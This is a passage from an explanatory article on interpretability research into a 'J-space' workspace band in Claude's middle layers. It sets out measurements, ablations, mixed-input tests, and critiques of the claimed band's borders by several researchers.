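Peakedness is the excess kurtosis of the scores $z$ in a reading, where $\mu$ is their mean and $\sigma$ their standard deviation:

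$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(z - \mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian distribution, which is roughly what random noise would give. If one token in a hundred scores 1 and all others score 0, it is about 95. The next measure in the table is persistence across token positions, not layers: how often the highest-scoring token in the reading at one position is still the highest-scoring a few positions later.

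One prompt shows both the persistence and the end of the band. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange" across a range of layers. It switched to "edly", the rest of the word, only in the final layers.

One estimate of the J-space's capacity came from approximating each state with more and more J-lens vectors until another improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the first third of the layers, this point came almost immediately. Across the band, the median was about 25 vectors, which explained at most 10 percent of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

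These 25 vectors need not stand for 25 separate ideas. The J-space behaves more like a current topic with its associated words than like a memory with 25 slots. When the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far appeared among the top 25 J-lens tokens in at least one layer of the band, and only one or two at any single layer. In lists of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. When the list moved on to another category, the old words disappeared within a few items.

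Gurnee and colleagues tested how strongly later components respond to J-lens vectors by passing single directions through the next layer's MLP and comparing the size of its output with the size for random directions. The ratio for J-lens vectors was about 1 before the band and rose to roughly 10 within it. The ratio stayed near 1 at every depth for the directions that individual MLP units write.

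Attention showed a similar bias. Gurnee and colleagues ranked the heads in the band by how strongly and faithfully each copies J-lens vectors from one position to another, then switched off the top 1 percent. At the worst-affected layers, 67 percent of the top 25 J-lens tokens remained, compared with 86 percent after they switched off random heads from the same layers. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. But when they implanted a thought in the model's states, it appeared in the model's reports in only 9 percent of trials instead of 54. These heads therefore matter much more for reports than for ordinary prediction.

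### A test that does not need the lens

All these measures rely on the J-lens, at least to choose the directions. To check the start of the band in another way, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model inputs that were halfway between two words. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and followed them with a mixture of the starting vectors $e_A$ and $e_B$ of two countries:

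$$(1 - \alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A$$

For sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and recorded the state at that position in every layer. They then measured how far the state had moved along the line from its version for pure $B$ to its version for pure $A$:

$$s_l(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_l(\alpha) - h_l(0)\big) \cdot \big(h_l(1) - h_l(0)\big)}{\|h_l(1) - h_l(0)\|^2}$$

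The share $s_l$ is always 0 for pure $B$ and 1 for pure $A$. A layer that merely passes the mixture on would give $s_l = \alpha$.

In early layers, the share rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From about 38 percent depth on, it stayed near 0 until $\alpha$ reached a threshold, then jumped to nearly 1. Because the threshold varied from trial to trial, Gurnee and colleagues measured $\alpha$ relative to each trial's threshold. Otherwise the average of the sharp jumps would have looked like a gradual rise. When they applied the J-lens to the same states, one of the two countries ranked highly from this depth on, even for the most ambiguous mixtures. A few layers earlier, this happened only for clear inputs.

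A sharp switch alone wouldn't identify a boundary, because many small steps can produce the same effect. If each layer turned a share $s$ into $3s^2 - 2s^3$, the switch would keep sharpening with depth, as its slope at the midpoint would grow by a factor of 1.5 per layer and reach about 58 after ten layers. In Claude, the switch was about equally sharp at all depths from 38 percent onwards. This fits a transition that is complete by then, although the switch may have kept sharpening beyond what the steps in $\alpha$ could resolve. The test supports only the lower border of the band, since the state stays committed through to the output. It also covers only choices between countries, with inputs that never occur in ordinary use.

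### From the measurements to a privileged band

The argument for a privileged band of layers combines these measurements with the interventions. Between about 38 and 92 percent depth, the J-lens gives peaked readings that persist across tokens and often name neither the input nor the next word. Later MLPs and attention heads respond more to the J-lens directions than to others. Swapping their contents changes what Claude reports and concludes but not how it continues a text. On this argument, these directions in these layers would have a role in report and flexible reasoning that other directions and layers lack.

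The evidence about directions is stronger than the evidence about layers. At the same layers, the J-space part of a concept vector affected reports far more, relative to its length, than the remainder did. The comparison between layers depends much more on the lens. If the J-lens failed in the early layers and its scores there were noise, peakedness would be near zero, the top token would change at random between positions, and J-lens vectors would fit the states no better than random directions. This single fault would produce all three signs at the same depth, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

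Gurnee and colleagues don't rule out such a failure, but they offer the mixed inputs as some evidence that the onset matters to how the model works. They also cite other researchers who found a distinct middle region with different methods. Janiak and colleagues, for example, found that middle-layer states stay stable over a range of mixed inputs and then switch abruptly.

Some of the measured properties follow partly from how the J-lens works. Ostrow and colleagues showed that averaging over later positions favours contents whose effects stay the same from token to token, so a J-lens reading is likely to persist across tokens whatever the layer's role. The small share of variance is also weak evidence that a level is privileged, because the J-lens selects directions regardless of how much the states vary along them.

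Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the potential for consciousness in AI systems, raise a similar objection to the evidence from later components in their contribution to the collection of responses by Dehaene and colleagues. A method that searches for directions with large effects should find influential ones, even if each acts through a different mechanism. This objection can't easily explain why the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors only within the band, since the method is the same at every depth. But if the lens fails in early layers, that would also explain why the directions it finds there aren't amplified.

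The percentages given for the borders are approximate. Neighbouring measurements lie about 4 percentage points apart, so a change that takes several layers can look like a single step. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the blocks look sharper than they are, and that in some models the transition is more gradual or the middle block divides into smaller blocks. The upper border is also weak because they chose it by looking at where the J-lens's readings turn into predictions of the next token. This must happen at some depth, because the J-lens is the same as the unembedding at the final state. They concede that they have no principled definition that separates workspace contents from preparations for the output.

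Even if the borders are right, the band is not uniform. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the number 21 reached the top of the J-lens reading at around 71 percent depth, 42 followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Nanda finds this sequence especially convincing because vectors built from average states, without the J-lens, took effect at the same depths.

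The same content can also have different functions at different depths. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment in which Claude read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for the implied country late in the band made that answer less likely under both instructions. Removing it early hardly affected Claude's ability to name the implied country, but when asked for a different one, Claude gave the forbidden answer about five times as often.

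Such differences matter for the distinction Butlin and his co-authors draw between a privileged set and a privileged stream. A set requires only that some representations be available for report and reasoning, and they consider the evidence for this strong. A stream also requires something that unifies these representations, such as shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it affects the rest of the network. Heads that preferentially copy J-lens vectors are the kind of evidence they want for a stream, but the published scores are averages, so a head might copy only part of the J-space. They also warn that the count of 25 active vectors may underestimate capacity, because it misses concepts without a token of their own. No one has yet explained how information gets into the J-space.

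Nanda has little doubt that the model has a working memory. To solve a problem in several steps, a model needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results, and anything that passes from one layer to the next must be in the residual stream. He is less sure of the structural details, including those of the band. He finds the evidence for them plausible but ambiguous enough to allow explanations he hasn't thought of, and he suspects some may not carry over to other models.

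### Units and all-or-none entry

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, see another difference between Claude and the brain. Their theory predicts a dedicated population of neurons with long-range connections, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else in the stream. They regard this as a detail of implementation that doesn't decide whether a machine can have a workspace. But to isolate Claude's workspace, a researcher has to specify directions as well as layers or units.

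They give more weight to what they call ignition. In the brain, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness either sets off a strong, widespread and lasting response or fades away, with little in between. They propose testing a model for this by showing it a picture at gradually increasing contrast. If ignition occurs, the J-space content should switch on suddenly at some contrast, while the states of earlier layers grow steadily stronger. They also ask whether one content blocks another, as happens when people attempt two demanding tasks at once.

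Gurnee and colleagues added the test with mixed countries afterwards. For the most ambiguous mixtures, the states from individual prompts fell into two groups, one near each country, and the groups were especially distinct in the J-space. In another added test, Claude did moderately worse at arithmetic while holding an unrelated concept in mind. Dehaene and Naccache take these results as signs of all-or-none representation and limited capacity, but they are unsure whether the limits resemble those of people. The mixtures vary which of two countries the input favours, but unlike the experiment with contrast, they always include a country to represent. They therefore show a sharp choice between two contents, but they do not show that a single weak content must cross a threshold to enter.

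Another test of memory across a delay has Claude read sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of other words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made Claude worse at completing sequences with longer gaps but not those without a gap. This is consistent with the J-space holding content ready for later use, but it doesn't show at what depth this happens.

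### The band in open models

Nanda and his collaborators repeated the comparison of layers on Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 64 layers. CKA between J-lens vectors again grouped the layers into blocks, but the blocks were less distinct. The middle region consisted of two or three overlapping bands, for a total of four or five bands rather than three. This result supports a distinction between early, middle and late layers more than it supports a single workspace with two sharp borders. Because Qwen is a different and weaker model than Claude, the result can't show how much of the sharpness of Claude's borders comes from measuring only 25 layers.

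Murphy and Brostow ran steering experiments that bear on the apparently empty early region, though they did not test for a band. When they steered one model with J-lens vectors rotated from another, the side effects matched those of the model's own vectors even more closely at 20 to 33 percent depth (a rank correlation of about 0.85) than in the middle layers (about 0.78). In Claude, that depth range lies before the band. Pure noise wouldn't agree between separately trained models, so the early vectors in these models capture something real about how changes in the state affect the output. However, the agreement could come from a few broad directions, since Claude's early J-lens vectors filled only a small part of the stream.

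Steering shows the effect of adding a direction, but not whether the model's own early states contain anything along it. With an open model, researchers could test this more directly by building vectors for intermediate concepts such as "France" from average states, without the J-lens, and swapping them separately at every layer. If swaps in the first third redirected later reasoning as reliably as swaps in the middle, the apparent emptiness of the early region would be an artifact of the J-lens. If swaps had an effect only from about a third of the way up, the evidence for the lower border would no longer depend on the J-lens.
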